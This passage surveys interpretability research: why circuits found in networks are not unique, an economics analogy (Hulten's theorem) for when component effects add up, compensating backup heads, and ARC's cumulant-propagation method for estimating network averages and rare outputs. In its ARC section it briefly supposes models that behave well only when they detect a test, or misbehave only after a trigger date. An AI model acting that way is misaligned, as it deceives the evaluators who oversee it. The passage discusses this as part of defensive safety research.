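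Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search completely. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They searched it for every circuit, here meaning a part of the network that still gives the right answer for every input when the rest is removed, and found 85. They then read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent readings per circuit, or more than 45,000 explanations in all.

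One neuron can have several correct readings. For example, a neuron that adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if we count any activation above 0.5 as "true", and an AND gate if we count only activations above 1.5. XOR can also be computed in several ways. "A or B, but not both" gives the same answers as "A without B, or B without A".

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations that the researchers found in this way rose from 38 to 910,000, and these counts left out many of the larger circuits. No network had exactly one explanation. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, but the number stopped falling at about four gates. The researchers also started with a candidate algorithm and looked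 for it in the network, as Geiger and colleagues do. They found fewer explanations this way, but less than 2% of the networks had only one.

Méloux and colleagues note that one can take a practical view and accept any explanation that predicts well. That is reasonable for XOR with inputs of 0 and 1, since there are only four possible inputs and every perfect circuit gets all four right. But nobody can check every input to a language model, so two circuits that produce the same outputs on all the prompts in a study may still lead to different predictions about new prompts or about the effects of changing the network.

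*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) looks for the same problem in three small language models. It builds on a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, whose researchers removed 18 neurons from a larger model. That model then answered a two-step riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba", the answer to the first step, instead of "Scar". Yavuz wrote similar two-step questions, chose 12 neurons for each, and overwrote their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. This made the model prefer the first-step answer in 28 of 32 cases. Overwriting 12 random neurons never had this effect.

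Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to change the answer in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer on its own. A researcher who had found only one of them and protected it from interference would have been wrong to predict that the answer was safe. Such pairs were more common when the model had been unsure of its answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff between sure and unsure after seeing some of the results.

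Different circuits do not always mean different computations. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task, varying only how common the copied words were. The circuits for common and rare words looked different. But connections that appeared only in the circuit for one type of word also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same method did detect a difference in small models that used two separate rules, so it can detect at least some such differences. In this case, someone predicting a model's behavior could have used any of the circuits.

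Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the method of analysis and got a less reassuring result. The study used GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, and the name-completion task from the 2022 circuit described earlier. Mahale combined thousands of settings that other researchers had used, such as how to ablate a component and how to score the effect. A typical pair of the resulting circuits shared only 4% of their connections, and what they did was almost unrelated. The most common result was a large circuit mainly in the early layers (41% of analyses), followed by a small circuit in the late layers (28%). The circuits agreed more than random ones of the same size, so they contained some information. Mahale's concern was whether companies could use such findings to document their systems under the EU's AI Act. The findings would be a poor basis for that if two auditors could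 reach opposite conclusions.

These two studies are compatible, since one changed the input and kept the method while the other mostly changed the method. A third possibility comes from *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), which reports that circuits from different versions of the same task sometimes work poorly on each other's examples. This suggests that a model may use several mechanisms for what researchers regard as one task. A single circuit would then be a poor guide to the whole task, however well it fitted the examples used to find it.

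Some of the ambiguity will remain whatever method researchers use. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that an interpretation makes sense only at a chosen level of detail, so one circuit can have a different correct interpretation at each level. Researchers can at least find out which disagreements affect a forecast. Makou and colleagues recommend testing every circuit on the inputs used to find the others, repeating the search several times, and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs.

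## When the effects of single parts can be added up

Researchers usually look for a circuit by changing one component at a time and measuring how much the output changes. But a new prompt changes thousands of activations at once, and further training changes most of the weights. To predict the result, researchers have to combine the separate measurements, and the simplest way is to add them up. Economists know fairly precisely when this works for an economy.

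### Small shocks to an economy

Suppose a storm makes one industry less productive, so that the same workers and materials yield less than before. The fall in the country's total output would seem to depend on who buys from that industry, what they make and how easily they can use something else. Hulten (1978), in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*, proved that for a small shock one number is enough, namely the industry's sales as a share of GDP. If several industries suffer shocks, the effects add up:

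change in log *Y* = *λ*₁ × (change in log *A*₁) + … + *λₙ* × (change in log *Aₙ*).

Here *Y* is total output, *Aᵢ* is the productivity of industry *i*, and *λᵢ* is its sales divided by GDP. A change of 0.01 in a logarithm is a change of about 1%. So if an industry whose sales equal 4% of GDP becomes 1% less productive, total output falls by 0.04%.

The shares can add up to more than 100%, because some industries sell to others. If mills sell £40 of flour to bakeries that sell £100 of bread, GDP is £100 but total sales are £140. When both industries become 1% more productive, output rises by 1.4%, since the bakeries have more flour and also get more bread from each bag.

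Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, assume that firms compete and take prices as given, every market clears, and doubling all of a firm's inputs doubles its output. Most importantly, they assume the economy is efficient, meaning that no rearrangement of workers and materials could produce more. In such an economy, an additional worker would add as much value in one industry as in another. Moving a few workers after a small shock therefore gains almost nothing, so an economist can ignore these moves.

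### Large shocks

Walmart and electricity production each have sales of about 4% of American GDP. According to Hulten's theorem, equal shocks to the two should do equal damage, but Baqaee and Farhi think a large loss of electricity would clearly be worse. The theorem is a first-order approximation, so it extends the slope at the starting point in a straight line. A large shock changes the slope because it changes the industry's sales as a share of GDP.

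In their simplest model, workers can't change industry and consumers buy every product directly. Take an industry with 4% of sales. If its productivity changes from 1 to *A*, total output changes from 1 to

*Y* = (0.04 × *A*^((*θ*−1)/*θ*) + 0.96)^(*θ*/(*θ*−1)),

where *θ* is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily buyers replace one product with another. The table shows what happens when the industry's productivity halves.

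| Elasticity of substitution | Fall in total output |
|---|---|
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 2.0% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% |
| 0.1 | 28.9% |

Hulten's formula gives 2.7% in every row. It is exact when the elasticity is 1 but badly wrong for a product that buyers can hardly replace.

Baqaee and Farhi applied a correction of Hulten's formula to the oil shocks of the 1970s. The price of a barrel rose from $3.50 in 1972 to a peak of $37 in 1980, while world production fell about 13% below its trend. Crude oil was 1.8% of world GDP in 1972, so Hulten's formula puts the loss of output at 1.8% × 13%, or 0.23%. By 1979 oil's share had risen to 7.6%. The correction uses the average of the two shares, 4.7%, which gives a loss of 0.61%, more than two and a half times as much. The 13% is a rough estimate, but the ratio between the two losses doesn't depend on it.

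An economist can only do this calculation afterwards, once the new share is known. An economist forecasting the loss in 1972 would have needed to know how the share would respond, which depends on the details of production that Hulten's theorem makes irrelevant for small shocks. Shocks to two industries at once also interact, so even the corrected effects of each one alone don't add up to the effect of both.

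### Giant firms

Hulten's theorem also matters for an older argument, that economists can ignore individual firms because their ups and downs cancel out. If a million equal firms each typically fluctuate by 10%, independently of one another, their total typically fluctuates by 10% divided by the square root of a million, or 0.01%.

*The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Gabaix, 2011) showed that this argument fails when a few firms are very large. If a firm has sales equal to 5% of GDP, a 10% change in its productivity would change total output by 0.5%. In the United States, the 100 largest firms have sales equal to about 30% of GDP, according to Marginal Revolution's *Is Real Business Cycle Theory Dead?* (2009). Gabaix estimated that shocks specific to these firms explain about one-third of the variation in US output growth.

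That estimate depends on how one separates shocks to a single firm from shocks that hit every firm, and Marginal Revolution calls the method plausible but debatable. A later study, *Firms, Destinations and Aggregate Fluctuations*, found that links between firms mattered about twice as much as the presence of very large firms.

A few parts can also have a disproportionate effect in neural networks. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) tested four language models on whether simple statements were true or false. Each model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, but replacing the activations of just one or two with those from the opposite verdict cut the model's preference for the right answer by more than half. Someone who assumed that the quirks of single neurons cancel out would not have predicted this.

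### A production network with the equations of a neural network

In one special case, an economy and a neural network follow the same equations. Gernhardt and Persson (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Neural and Production Networks*, consider a producer whose output is

*Y* = *A* × *x*₁^*α*₁ × … × *xₙ*^*αₙ*,

where the *x*'s are quantities of inputs and the *α*'s are positive numbers whose sum, *Φ*, is less than 1. Economists call this the Cobb–Douglas form. The producer guesses what price its product will fetch and buys the inputs that would maximise its profit at that price. Its output is then

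log *Y* = *w*₁ log *p*₁ + … + *wₙ* log *pₙ* + *z*,

where the *p*'s are the prices of the inputs, each *wᵢ* is −*αᵢ*/(1 − *Φ*), and *z* is a constant. Gernhardt and Persson assume that the product actually sells for 1/(1 + *Y*), so that

log price = −log(1 + e^(*w*₁ log *p*₁ + … + *wₙ* log *pₙ* + *z*)).

This is the formula for a neuron with an upside-down smoothed ReLU as its activation function. The price then becomes an input for the next producer. For example, a producer with two *α*'s of 0.25 has two weights of −0.5. If it makes 1 unit and the price of one input doubles, it cuts output to about 0.71 units, and its own price rises from 0.50 to 0.59.

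The match is not complete, because all the weights are negative. A more expensive input can only make the product more expensive, so no chain of these producers can turn a higher price into a lower one. To get around this, Gernhardt and Persson add a producer that can make either of two products and chooses the more profitable one. A network with such producers can imitate any function, and Gernhardt and Persson conclude that nobody can put a limit on how large or complicated an economy's response to a small shock might be.

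Like the universal approximation theorem, this describes what is possible, and they offer no evidence that real economies behave this way. They simulated an imaginary country with 33 producers that adjusted their methods after each error in predicting prices. Its exports grew to match all six demand patterns they tried better, but for three of them it was still right less than 55% of the time.

The equivalence shows that the trouble with addition comes from nonlinearity. In Baqaee and Farhi's work, Cobb–Douglas producers are the special case in which Hulten's formula is exact for shocks of any size. Gernhardt and Persson also use Cobb–Douglas producers, but they get the opposite result because they add a curved demand function. Without some such curve, layers of producers would collapse into one weighted sum of log prices, just as layers of neurons would collapse into a weighted sum of their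 inputs without the kink at zero.

### The same approximation inside a network

Interpretability researchers often estimate effects in the same way as Hulten. Suppose they want to know how the output would change if the activations of *n* components went from *a*₁, …, *aₙ* to *b*₁, …, *bₙ*. They calculate

change in output ≈ *g*₁ × (*b*₁ − *a*₁) + … + *gₙ* × (*bₙ* − *aₙ*),

where *gᵢ* is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when *aᵢ* changes very slightly. When the *b*'s come from another prompt, the method goes by the name of attribution patching. The gradients do the job of the sales shares. An economist can read those shares from company accounts because prices in an efficient economy reflect what each product is worth. Neurons have no prices, but the calculation that adjusts weights during training also produces every gradient at once. An estimate for a million components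 therefore costs about as much as a few runs of the model, whereas patching each component separately would take a million runs.

Each term uses a slope measured with everything else held fixed, so the sum can be wrong even with only two components. Suppose the output is max(*a*, *b*), the larger of two activations. A network can compute this with a single ReLU if it can add *b* back, because max(*a*, *b*) = *b* + relu(*a* − *b*).

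Now let *a* = *b* = 1. Setting either one to zero leaves the output unchanged, because max(0, 1) = max(1, 0) = 1. Setting both to zero lowers it by 1. The two single effects add up to 0, so a researcher who relied on them would conclude that neither component does anything.

Gradients fail in a different way. If *a* is 1.01 and *b* is 1, the output depends on *a* alone, so the gradient is 1 for *a* and 0 for *b*. The formula predicts that removing *a* will lower the output by 1.01. It actually falls by 0.01, because *b* is almost as large.

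The same function can appear in Baqaee and Farhi's model of an economy. If two industries make perfect substitutes and workers can move freely between them, total output is the larger of the two productivities, since everyone works in the more productive industry. Adding up single effects can also overestimate the combined effect. If the output is min(*a*, *b*), the smaller of the two, removing either component changes it by 1, so the single effects add up to 2, but removing both changes it by only 1.

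### Components that compensate for one another

The backup heads described earlier behave something like max(*a*, *b*). In 2022, researchers found some in GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit, usually called the indirect-object circuit. Attention heads called name movers copy the right name to the output. When the researchers removed these heads, backup name movers took over the copying.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference the backups make. In the intact model, the right name scored 2.57 higher than the wrong one, which makes it about 13 times as likely. Removing all three main name movers lowered this margin only to 2.29, or about 10 to 1, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

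In 2023 McGrath and colleagues found that when one layer of a 7-billion-weight Chinchilla model is removed, another can compensate. They called this the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024) traced part of the compensation to normalisation, a step that rescales the network's activity. Because of this rescaling, removing one contribution can make the others count for more. Another part came from neurons that normally counteract the output of an earlier attention head, and do so less when that head is removed. They judged the process noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

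More recent work has made the effect easier to account for. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divide the result of an ablation into exact parts:

fall in margin = *D* − *R* − *B* − *N*.

*D* is the direct contribution of the removed heads. *R* comes from suppression heads, which normally reduce the score of the name the model favours, and reduce it by less once the removal has lowered that score. *B* is the change in all other heads and MLP layers, and *N* is the effect of normalisation. When ten heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, compensation restored 0.97 of the margin, of which 0.32 was *R*, 0.51 was *B* and about 0.14 was *N*.

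They then compared six Pythia models, which differ in size but learned from the same text in the same order. In the smallest, with 410 million weights, damage of 0.5 led to about 0.55 of compensation, so the model ended up slightly better at the task than before. In the largest, with 12 billion weights, 0.38 of the 0.5 remained as a loss. One reason is that the large model had much less suppression to release, 0.2 of the margin instead of 1.1. The experiment covers only one task with formulaic sentences, but a researcher who concluded from the small model that these heads hardly matter would be badly wrong about the large one.

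Ahmad and colleagues argue that nothing switches on after an ablation at all. In their true-or-false task, they turned the signal in the one or two key neurons up or down and measured the contribution of other components further along. They describe the strength of the signal by a number *λ*, which is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the neurons carry no information about the verdict and −1 when they carry the opposite verdict. The contribution of another component was close to a straight line,

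*E*(*λ*) = *c* + *γλ*.

Suppose that *c* is 0.1 and *γ* is −0.3. The component contributes −0.2 in the normal model, so it works against the right answer. If a researcher removes the signal, the component's contribution rises to 0.1. The component follows the same rule in both cases, although it looks like a backup that switches on when the signal is removed.

Of 81 components that the key neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three values of *λ* explained between 65% and 91% of the variation at two held-out values. The weights alone also predicted fairly well which slopes would be steep, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82, so someone could estimate the compensation before removing anything. But the researchers had picked components whose weights favour words about truth or falsehood, and the straight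 line holds only within the normal range of the signal. An ordinary ablation may fall outside that range, since setting a neuron to zero corresponds to a different *λ* on every prompt.

Seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test in the indirect-object circuit also followed the rule, all with negative slopes. But Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the backup heads in this circuit don't all behave the same way. One lowered the margin by 0.36 in the intact model and raised it by 0.24 once the name movers were removed, which is what a negative slope would produce. Another head's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Three others had about the same effect with or without the name movers, so they were not really backups.

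### Which component is responsible

How important a head appears can depend heavily on the experiment, as it did for the strongest name mover. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues copied this head's normal activation into a run where the model had no basis for choosing the right name, the margin rose by 2.58, and the head ranked first of the model's 144. When they instead overwrote its activation in a normal run with one from the other prompt, the margin fell by only 0.29, and the head ranked twelfth.

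They call the difference between the two results the interaction effect:

interaction = (loss from removing the head in a working run) − (gain from restoring it in a failing run).

For this head, the difference is 0.29 − 2.58, or about −2.28 using the unrounded values. A negative value means the head matters less when the rest of the model is working, as would happen if other components could do the same job. Heads that detect a repeated name show the opposite pattern. Restoring one alone does almost nothing, because later heads also need the other parts of the circuit, but removing one from a working run hurts performance.

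So if ablating a component changes nothing, a researcher can conclude only that the behaviour doesn't need that component while everything else is in place. The component may still play a part, and removing it along with others might change the behaviour. A large effect also doesn't show that a component produces the behaviour by itself, as the "Nobel Peace" circuit illustrated.

The effects of whole groups of heads don't always add up either. Disabling the 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit lowered the margin by 4.75, and disabling only the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. If these effects added up, disabling all 144 would lower the margin by 6.19, but it fell by 3.68, less than when only the circuit was disabled. The heads outside the circuit raise the margin by 1.44 when the circuit is working and lower it by 1.08 when it isn't, so whether they support the behaviour depends on the state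 of the circuit.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also worked out when interactions are small. If *m* is the change in a component's activation and *r* is the change in the activity that bypasses it, then

interaction = *m* × *C* × *r*,

where *C* is the average curvature of the output over the range between the two prompts. (With many neurons, *m* and *r* are lists of numbers and *C* is a table.) The interaction disappears if the later layers act as a straight line over that range, and it is small if the two prompts produce similar activity. This is close to the condition for Hulten's theorem, which also holds for small changes or in an economy without the relevant kind of curvature.

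Researchers ranked GPT-2 small's attention heads twice, once by removing them and once by restoring them. When the two prompts differed only in whether a noun was singular or plural, the rankings had a correlation of 0.996. When the second prompt used other names and repeated none of them, the correlation fell to 0.51, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. Single measurements are therefore most reliable for comparing nearly identical prompts and don't help much in predicting behaviour on very different ones.

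Methods that add up the effects of single parts can also look more reliable than they are. Researchers sometimes check their methods on small transformers that they compiled from ordinary programs, so they already know how the models work. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interactions between parts in 99 of 129 such models, so a method that adds up effects could pass this test and still fail on a real language model.

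### The cost of measuring interactions

For two components, a researcher can measure the interaction by subtracting the two single effects from the effect of removing both. In the example of max(*a*, *b*), this gives 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. With three components, there are three pairwise interactions to measure, plus any interaction among all three that the pairs don't account for. In general, the effect of removing a set of components is the sum of their single effects and the interactions in every subset of two or more.

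That sum is exact but impractical to compute for a network with many components. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, and each subset needs its own run on every prompt. Stopping at pairs would be feasible for heads, but it would miss a function that three components can each perform, because the third would still perform it after any two were removed.

Gong and colleagues reduce the number of runs needed by starting from a set of components already known to be important. They remove each remaining component, first with the known set in place and then without it, and look for components whose removal has a larger effect when the known set is gone. This measures the sum of a candidate's interactions with the known set without measuring each one separately. It takes two runs for each candidate and two more for comparison, or 284 runs for the 141 heads other than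 the main name movers.

The second measurement is essential. Gong and colleagues proved that in an intact model, a completely idle backup can be impossible to distinguish from a component that does nothing, even if its activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it are all known. For instance, in max(*a*, *b*) with *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, *b* has a gradient of 0 and removing it has no effect, but it determines the output if *a* is removed.

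In the indirect-object circuit, their method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, against 50% by chance. The best method that used only the intact model reached 67%. But the researchers had to know the main name movers first, and their method was much weaker elsewhere. In tests on four kinds of mechanism, the average rank correlation between its scores and the compensation each head actually provided was only 0.12.

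Economists have the same difficulty and partly deal with it by making assumptions. Baqaee and Farhi needed to know how easily each industry could replace each of its inputs, but nobody had estimates that detailed, so their model of the American economy uses just three elasticities throughout. A researcher with a network's files can measure any interaction instead of assuming it, but the 30 million features of the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku form about 450 trillion pairs.

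## Calculating a network's average behaviour from its weights

Nobody can measure 450 trillion interactions one at a time. But to know how a network behaves on average, it may be enough to know how its activations tend to vary together, which the weights determine. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, is trying to calculate such averages without running the network. This is the most literal attempt by any research programme to derive a whole network's behaviour from its parts.

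The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is mainly concerned with catastrophic behaviour too rare to show up in tests. It hopes to estimate the probability of such behaviour from a model's weights and then train the model to lower that estimate. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of ARC's researchers, argues, much as Segerie does, that checking components one by one would not reveal a tendency to deceive people.

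### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that a calculation from the weights can always estimate an average at least as well as running the network on a random sample of inputs for the same computing time. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) calls this the matching sampling principle. For every type of network *M*, there should be a method that takes the weights, a short explanation of their structure and a tolerance *ε*, and gives an estimate with

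(estimate − true average)² ≤ *ε*² × (variance of *M*'s output).

The right-hand side is the squared error expected from 1/*ε*² random runs, and the method may take about as long as those runs would. If *ε* is 0.01, the method has to match the accuracy of 10,000 runs.

The principle as stated has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC therefore divides the input into two parts, *c* and *x*, and requires the method to estimate the average over *x* for a randomly chosen *c*. A short explanation cannot list the answer for every *c*.

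The method must also be "mechanistic", a word ARC has not managed to define formally. Roughly, this means never assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network reads strings of *n* binary digits, and nothing known about its structure suggests an average output other than 0. A researcher tries 100 inputs and gets an output of 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1, but a mechanistic method would give 100/2ⁿ, because the researcher has found no reason why the other inputs should behave the same way. This rule guards against a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, though the estimate it gives here seems perverse. If the output really is always 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation of why, which the method can use.

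Knowing a network's structure can greatly reduce the sampling needed to estimate the probability of a rare event. Suppose that a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling whole runs would take about 10¹⁸ of them, while measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million. But if the conditions share a cause, the probability could be as high as one in a million.

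These explanations only have to be useful to an algorithm. ARC doesn't expect people to understand them, and they may be as long as the network and just as hard to read. Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection that nobody can compress a terabyte of weights into a paragraph therefore doesn't apply to them.

### An exact answer for one layer

In the simplest case, the calculation is exact. Suppose that a network's inputs are independent draws from a standard bell curve (a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1). A neuron's weighted sum then also follows a bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation |*w*| = √(*w*₁² + … + *wₙ*²). A ReLU turns the negative half into zeros, which leaves an average activation of

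|*w*|/√(2π) ≈ 0.399 × |*w*|.

For example, a neuron with weights 3 and 4 has |*w*| = 5, so its average activation is 1.995. A neuron with weights 0.8 and −0.6 has |*w*| = 1, so its average activation is 0.399. If the network's output is the first activation minus twice the second, its average is 1.995 − 0.798, or about 1.20. Estimating this average by sampling, with a typical error of 0.01, would require about 100,000 random inputs.

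The average of a sum is always the sum of the averages, so one layer's average output is easy to calculate by adding up its neurons' average contributions, even if their activations are related.

### Why deeper layers need corrections

Suppose we now feed this output, *y*, into another ReLU. We can't get the new average by applying the ReLU to 1.20, because *y* is negative for some inputs and the ReLU changes those values to zero. We need to know how *y* is distributed as well as its average.

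The two neurons here are independent, so their variances add up and *y* has a standard deviation *σ* of 3.14. If *y* followed a bell curve with mean *μ* = 1.20, the average after the ReLU would be

*μΦ*(*a*) + *σφ*(*a*) = 1.94,

where *a* is *μ*/*σ*, *φ*(*a*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *a*, and *Φ*(*a*) is the area under it to the left of *a*. The true average is 1.67. The formula is too high because *y* is lopsided, with a long tail of large positive values from the first neuron.

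Cumulants are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first is the mean, the second is the variance, the third measures lopsidedness, and the fourth measures how heavy the tails are. The third and all later cumulants are zero for a bell curve, so they show how far a distribution departs from that shape. In this example, correcting for the third cumulant subtracts *σ* × (*s*/6) × *a* × *φ*(*a*), where *s*, the third cumulant divided by *σ*³, is 1.23. This lowers the estimate to 1.85, and a similar correction for the fourth cumulant lowers it to 1.78.

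Progress is slow because *y* combines only two neurons. A sum of hundreds of small, nearly unrelated terms is usually much closer to a bell curve, so it needs fewer and smaller corrections. Average behaviour should therefore be easiest to calculate for wide networks with random weights.

### Cumulant propagation

ARC introduced its method, cumulant propagation, in 2022. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, made it accurate enough to compete with sampling. The networks in question are MLPs, with no attention heads. The method works as follows:

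1. Choose the highest order of cumulant to track, *K*. With *K* = 2, the method tracks means, variances and covariances, which measure how pairs of neurons vary together. With *K* = 3, it also tracks how neurons vary together in threes.
2. Begin with the inputs. All their means are 0, all their variances are 1, and every other cumulant is 0.
3. Work out the cumulants of the next layer's weighted sums. This step is exact. For two neurons *i* and *j*, the covariance is the sum of *wᵢₐ* × *wⱼ_b* × Cov(*xₐ*, *x_b*) over every pair of inputs *a* and *b*. Higher orders follow the same pattern with more weights in each term.
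4. Work out how the ReLU changes the cumulants. This step is approximate. The method replaces the ReLU with a series of polynomials chosen to fit well under a bell curve, and drops the terms that should be small.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each layer, then read off the mean of the output.

In a random network of width *n* (with *n* neurons in each layer), the covariance between two different neurons is typically about 1/√*n*, so its higher powers soon become negligible and can be dropped. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, so Wu and colleagues separately handle terms in which the same neuron appears more than once. When they left out this adjustment and a related one, the error stopped falling with width.

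A table of third-order cumulants for 256 neurons has about 17 million entries (256³), and a fourth-order table has over 4 billion. From the third order up, the method can store these tables as products of smaller ones, which makes it faster by a factor of about *n* without changing the answer.

### Results for random networks

Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers, their best method reaches a typical error of *ε* in time proportional to *n*/*ε*². Sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/*ε*², because each run uses about *n*² weights per layer. Doubling the width *n* therefore doubles the method's speed advantage over sampling. The proof requires *ε* to be no larger than about 1/*n* and covers only polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLUs.

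Experiments on ReLU networks used about 17 billion random inputs per network to establish the correct answers. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases it needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations to reach the same accuracy. With two hidden layers, it did about 1,000 times better than sampling, but with eight, the fourth-order version did worse.

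These savings are in operations, not in time. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method is often slower than sampling on a real computer, because nobody has seriously tried to optimise the code. That is probably fixable. The method's dependence on depth is a more basic problem. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most

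*c* × (*L*/*n*)^*K*,

where *L* is the number of hidden layers and *c* is a number that depends on *K*. If that is right, going from 4 to 32 layers at the same width could increase the error of the third-order version 512 times.

They also think the matching sampling principle holds far beyond such networks. If so, someone could, for example, estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another from the rules and the two networks' strategies, without having them play. So far, they have shown that the principle holds only for some untrained networks.

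### Estimating rare outputs

The method's advantage grows when the event is rare. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that gives 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. Using about as many operations as 5,695 random runs, their method estimated probabilities of about 1 in 570,000 with a typical error of less than 30%. At that probability, 5,695 random runs would usually include no inputs above 3, and a single one would make the estimate about 100 times too high. The method outperformed every alternative they tried until the probability fell to nearly 1 in 57 million.

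Methods that look inside the network have been less successful with trained language models. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) describes experiments with Gabriel Wu on transformers with one to four layers. The methods had to estimate the probability that a particular token, such as "tree", got the highest score. Hilton and Wu chose tokens for which this probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method the computing time of about 100,000 runs. They used a billion runs to get the correct answers.

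Their best internal method splits the network's final activity on each input into two pieces and combines every first piece with every second one. A thousand runs then provide a million artificial examples, and a sorting trick avoids having to check them one by one. This assumes that the two pieces are independent. It beat ordinary sampling but lost to importance sampling, which deliberately draws inputs that are likely to produce the event and then corrects for having done so:

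probability = average of [1 if the event happens, otherwise 0] × *D*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*).

Here *D*(*x*) is the normal probability of input *x*, and *Q*(*x*) is its probability when sampling is altered. If the event happens in 10% of the altered samples, and each input that causes it is 100,000 times as likely under *Q* as under *D*, the estimate is 0.1/100,000, or one in a million.

The comparison did not cleanly separate internal from external methods, because importance sampling used the network's gradients to choose its inputs and the internal method looked only at the last layer. Hilton still expects internal methods to be necessary eventually, because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the event. For example, a model might behave badly only once it detects that the year is 2032, and it might recognise any newspaper a tester could write as fake. Someone who could read the weights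 might find the neurons that check the date and work out what would happen if they all became active together.

### A public contest

In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd invited the public to improve on ARC's results. Contestants had to write a program that estimates, within a fixed number of operations, the average activations in the last layer of a random network. They could use any method, including sampling, but ARC wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best methods to avoid sampling altogether.

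That expectation failed in the first main phase, which used networks with 32 hidden layers of 256 neurons. Sampling-based methods tended to do best, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The contestant jamesrahenry collected the published methods in *A technique census of Phase 1*. Tracking third-order cumulants had reduced the error by a factor of 46 in networks with 4 layers, but only by a factor of 1.3 in networks with 32. One contestant found that an error in the estimated mean stays the same size as it passes through a layer, so errors from all 32 layers accumulate. These errors also partly cancel, so fixing only some of them could make the final answer worse.

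Several of the leading published entries still used sampling, but spread their 66,048 input directions as evenly as possible instead of picking them at random. jamesrahenry's update describes an improved cumulant method from Team Puffi that had 77% less error than ARC's third-order version. Its error was still about eight times that of the evenly spread inputs. The same team had more success using cumulants to assist sampling. They calculated averages for the first nine layers, compared these with the sampled averages, and used the difference to correct the final estimate, which reduced the squared error by 17.6%.

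For the second phase, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower, with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, partly to give cumulant methods a better chance. This lowered the ratio *L*/*n* from 1/8 to 1/64, the same as in ARC's own four-layer test. In September, 504aldo's *Everything we tried* reported a cumulant method that scored about 200 times better than sampling on a measure combining error and computation. It ranked around tenth five weeks before entries closed. So cumulant methods can work well in a 16-layer network if it is wide enough.

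Part of 504aldo's improvement came from a pattern in the fourth-order cumulants. Tracking them properly would have used nearly the whole budget, but 504aldo found that multiplying each layer's covariances by a single number approximated the important part. This halved the error without using more of the budget. 504aldo fitted the numbers to eight sample networks and doesn't know why the pattern holds, so it may fail for other kinds of network.

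### What training changes

Cumulant propagation works on random networks because their weights are unrelated to one another. Training creates relationships between weights, and the method can miss their effects. Suppose, for example, that three signals are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and that the third always equals the product of the other two. Any two of them are uncorrelated, so a method that tracks only means and covariances would estimate a 1 in 8 chance that all three are +1, when the actual chance is 1 in 4. A third-order method would detect this relationship, but a trained network might have one that involves 20 neurons, and no method can track every group of 20.

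The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s proposed solution is "advice", the short explanation in the matching sampling principle. The method would use this advice to identify which of the many high-order connections matter in a particular network. ARC suggests the advice might describe a more structured random distribution, so that the trained weights look like a typical draw from it instead of a very unlikely draw from the original distribution.

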